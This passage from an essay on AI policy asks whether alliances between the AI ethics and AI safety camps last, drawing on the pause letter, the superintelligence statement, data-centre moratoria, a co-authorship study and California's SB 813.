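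The letter cited the paper on the dangers of large language models that preceded Gebru's departure from Google. Within days, Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell set out the ethics camp's objections. They accused companies of exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power, and traced the letter's emphasis on imaginary "digital minds" to longtermism.

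Yet the two sides agreed on much of what governments should do. The letter called for independent experts to audit safety protocols, a certification system, and ways to label synthetic media. Gebru and colleagues said they supported some of its recommendations, including labelling, and had proposed similar ones themselves. They also wanted companies to document their training data and take responsibility for their products. The two sides disagreed mainly about why AI was dangerous and who had the standing to say so. We would expect this under Sabatier's framework, since those are core beliefs and labelling is a secondary one.

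No leading company paused. Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, less than four months after signing, which illustrates why Levi and Murphy stress credible commitments. But the letter influenced reformers. When the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed the first version of SB 813 in 2025, its staff quoted the letter at length to show why regulation was urgent, then added, "Clearly no such pause has occurred."

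In October 2023, seven months after the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute published a reformist letter with Encode Justice, a youth organisation that began by campaigning against biased algorithms in the bail system. The two groups, which had roots in different camps, called for three American policies, including AI licensing, to address both present harms and emerging threats. Encode Justice, now called Encode, later sought changes to SB 813, but the Future of Life Institute wasn't among that bill's listed supporters.

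In October 2025, the institute again called for a ban. Its new statement sought to prohibit developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The signatories crossed party lines. They included Hinton, Bengio, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, who had advised Obama and Biden. Mary Robinson, a former UN human rights commissioner, also signed, but the names that drew attention did not include the best-known critics from AI ethics.

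This breadth makes the statement a poor test of cooperation between the camps. A conservative broadcaster and a computer scientist may agree that superintelligence would be a disaster even if neither has worked on discrimination. A researcher who thinks talk of superintelligence is advertising for AI companies would have to accept the premise they most want to challenge in order to sign. The institute has since added a Pro-Human AI Declaration and a Pro-Human Assembly to its projects, so it is trying to build something more lasting than a list of signatures.

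Moratoria on data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI, could appeal to both camps more easily. People who live near data centres worry about water, noise and electricity bills. People in AI safety may want fewer data centres because less computing power would slow the development of frontier models. In August 2025, St Charles, Missouri, stopped accepting new data centre proposals for a year. That December, more than 230 environmental and community groups asked Congress for a national moratorium, and Senator Bernie Sanders called for one too.

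A coalition against data centres, like the campaign for pure food, could be broad because its members have different reasons for joining, but those differences may also make it easy to split. A company can promise to build its own power plant and recycle its water, which might satisfy the neighbours but would do nothing about the risk of losing control of AI. The core of the campaign against data centres has so far been environmental and local groups rather than an established alliance between AI ethics and AI safety.

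### Who writes papers with whom

Research on co-authorship is another way to judge how fragile the links between the camps are. Roytburg and Miller selected 6,442 papers from 102,329 at 12 conferences. They labelled each author as safety, ethics or mixed, and drew a network linking co-authors.

The paper's main finding, that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one camp, is narrower than it sounds. The reported shares for each camp are lower, at 73.5% of safety authors' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics authors' collaborations. These three figures are consistent if the calculation leaves out authors with a mixed record. For every 100 links between the camps, the two lower percentages imply about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 of 591 links, or 83.1%, are internal.

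The figure seems to exclude the mixed authors, who make up 51% of the network. The divide among the remaining authors is still large. If they chose co-authors without regard to camp, only about half of their links would be to people in their own camp.

Roytburg and Miller also write in their abstract that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the camps, but their detailed results give this figure for authors instead. They found the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety author and each ethics author, and the 5% of authors with the most collaborators appeared on 88.1% of these chains. This makes the connection sound fragile, since it would depend on about 230 people.

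But the concentration has little to do with the quarrel between ethics and safety. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random, the top 5% still appeared on 86.4% of the chains. A few prolific researchers connect almost everyone in this network, as they probably do in most sciences. A better sign of separation is that fewer safety–ethics pairs could reach each other within five steps (16.9%, against 21.5% with shuffled labels), though the gap is modest.

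The dependence on a few people matters even if it isn't unique to these fields. Casper and Bommasani, for example, have each worked on projects that connect the camps, and Van Dyke and Amos would count them as bridge builders. If a few people like them left, a good deal of contact between the camps could end. An alliance between organisations should be sturdier because an organisation can replace the person who attends the meetings.

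Co-authorship is a weak guide to policy alliances, though. Most people in those alliances don't publish at machine learning conferences. A study like this would miss almost all of the campaign against killer robots, as well as Encode, trade unions and the state legislators who write audit bills. Writing a paper together also requires much closer agreement than supporting the same bill, and some co-authors may want opposite laws. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that their method captures direct partnership but misses other kinds of intellectual exchange. Because they combined the papers from 2020 to 2025 into one network, they also can't show whether collaborators stayed together after a setback.

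### The tests applied

The table covers the main alliances and campaigns on each side. "Unclear" means that public evidence doesn't settle the question.

| Effort | Aim | Same groups still acting together? | Survived a defeat or change of government? | Result in force? | Serves both camps? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework and consortium | Reform | Unclear | The framework did; the alliance is unclear | Yes, under revision | Yes, for now |
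| EU rules for general-purpose models | Reform | Mostly separate campaigns | Unclear | Yes | Yes, but safety more than ethics |
| Safe harbour for AI researchers | Reform | A few individuals | Unclear | Partial promises from companies | Yes, where they apply |
| California SB 813 | Reform | Too early | Too early | Yes | It could |
| Treaty on autonomous weapons | Ban, now partly reform | Yes, in parallel | Yes | No | It would |
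| City bans on face recognition | Ban | Mainly the ethics camp | Some campaigns did | In some cities | Mainly ethics |
| AI Act prohibitions | Ban | Mainly the ethics camp | Unclear | Yes | Mainly ethics |
| 2023 pause letter | Ban (temporary) | No sign of it | No | No | No |
| 2025 superintelligence statement | Ban | Too early | Too early | No | Disputed |
| Data-centre moratoria | Ban (temporary) | Too early | Too early | In some places | They could |

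Only the effort for a weapons treaty clearly passes both tests of an alliance, but it has not produced a treaty. All four reformist efforts produced something that still exists, whereas the pause letter and the superintelligence statement produced no restrictions. Reformers could reasonably prefer this record, since a law protects people whether or not its supporters still cooperate.

But when nobody maintains the alliance, its reforms can be weakened. When NIST changed the consortium's agreement, the members had no joint organisation through which to respond, and discrimination was dropped from the EU code's mandatory list after the campaigns for the law had ended. Bans can be weakened too, as happened in New Orleans, but the public can more easily notice a council repealing a ban than a committee moving a risk from one list to another.

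How governments divide up the work may also matter more than the choice between audits and bans. Van Dyke and Amos cite research suggesting that American unions and environmental groups cooperate less because the government handles their issues separately. The EU similarly put hiring software under one set of rules and frontier models under another. The weapons talks, by contrast, give both camps a single forum and a date to return.

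### Why the comparison is uneven

One durable alliance is too few to support a general rule. Leaving out the two efforts that came mainly from the ethics camp, four sought reforms and four sought bans. If all eight were equally likely to last, there would be a 50% chance that the only one to do so was seeking a ban.

A small change in definitions would also reverse the result. The campaign against killer robots now wants to prohibit some weapons and regulate others. If it counts as reformist, the only clearly durable alliance was for reform.

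The efforts differ greatly in age. In his framework, Sabatier recommends studying a policy for at least ten years, and only the weapons campaign has lasted that long. SB 813's broad coalition formed in 2026, so it is too new to show whether it will last. Older efforts also get more attention because they survived, and people may have forgotten short-lived alliances for audits that left no law or document.

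Funding also complicates the comparison. The weapons campaign has its own staff, whereas no secretariat brings ethics and safety groups together to work on audits. If a funder paid for one, the reformist alliance might last as long as the weapons campaign. But the funding gap between the camps would create a new problem. Van Dyke and Amos note that a rich partner may try to control a coalition, or that others may suspect it of trying. An ethics group with a few employees would have good reason to worry about joining an audit secretariat funded by safety donors.

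The goals also differ in difficulty. California could pass SB 813 without requiring any company to undergo an audit, but a weapons treaty needs the consent of countries that want to build the weapons. Weak demands tend to produce results sooner, which makes reformist alliances look more successful even if audits aren't the better cause. Continued failure may even help keep a campaign together, since its members still have something to fight for.

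The comparison will be fairer by 2028, the deadline for California's system for regulating verification organisations, NIST's review of its framework and the weapons talks. If Eticas, Oakland Privacy, Encode and the Alliance for Secure AI are still pressing California together then, the reformists will also have a durable alliance.
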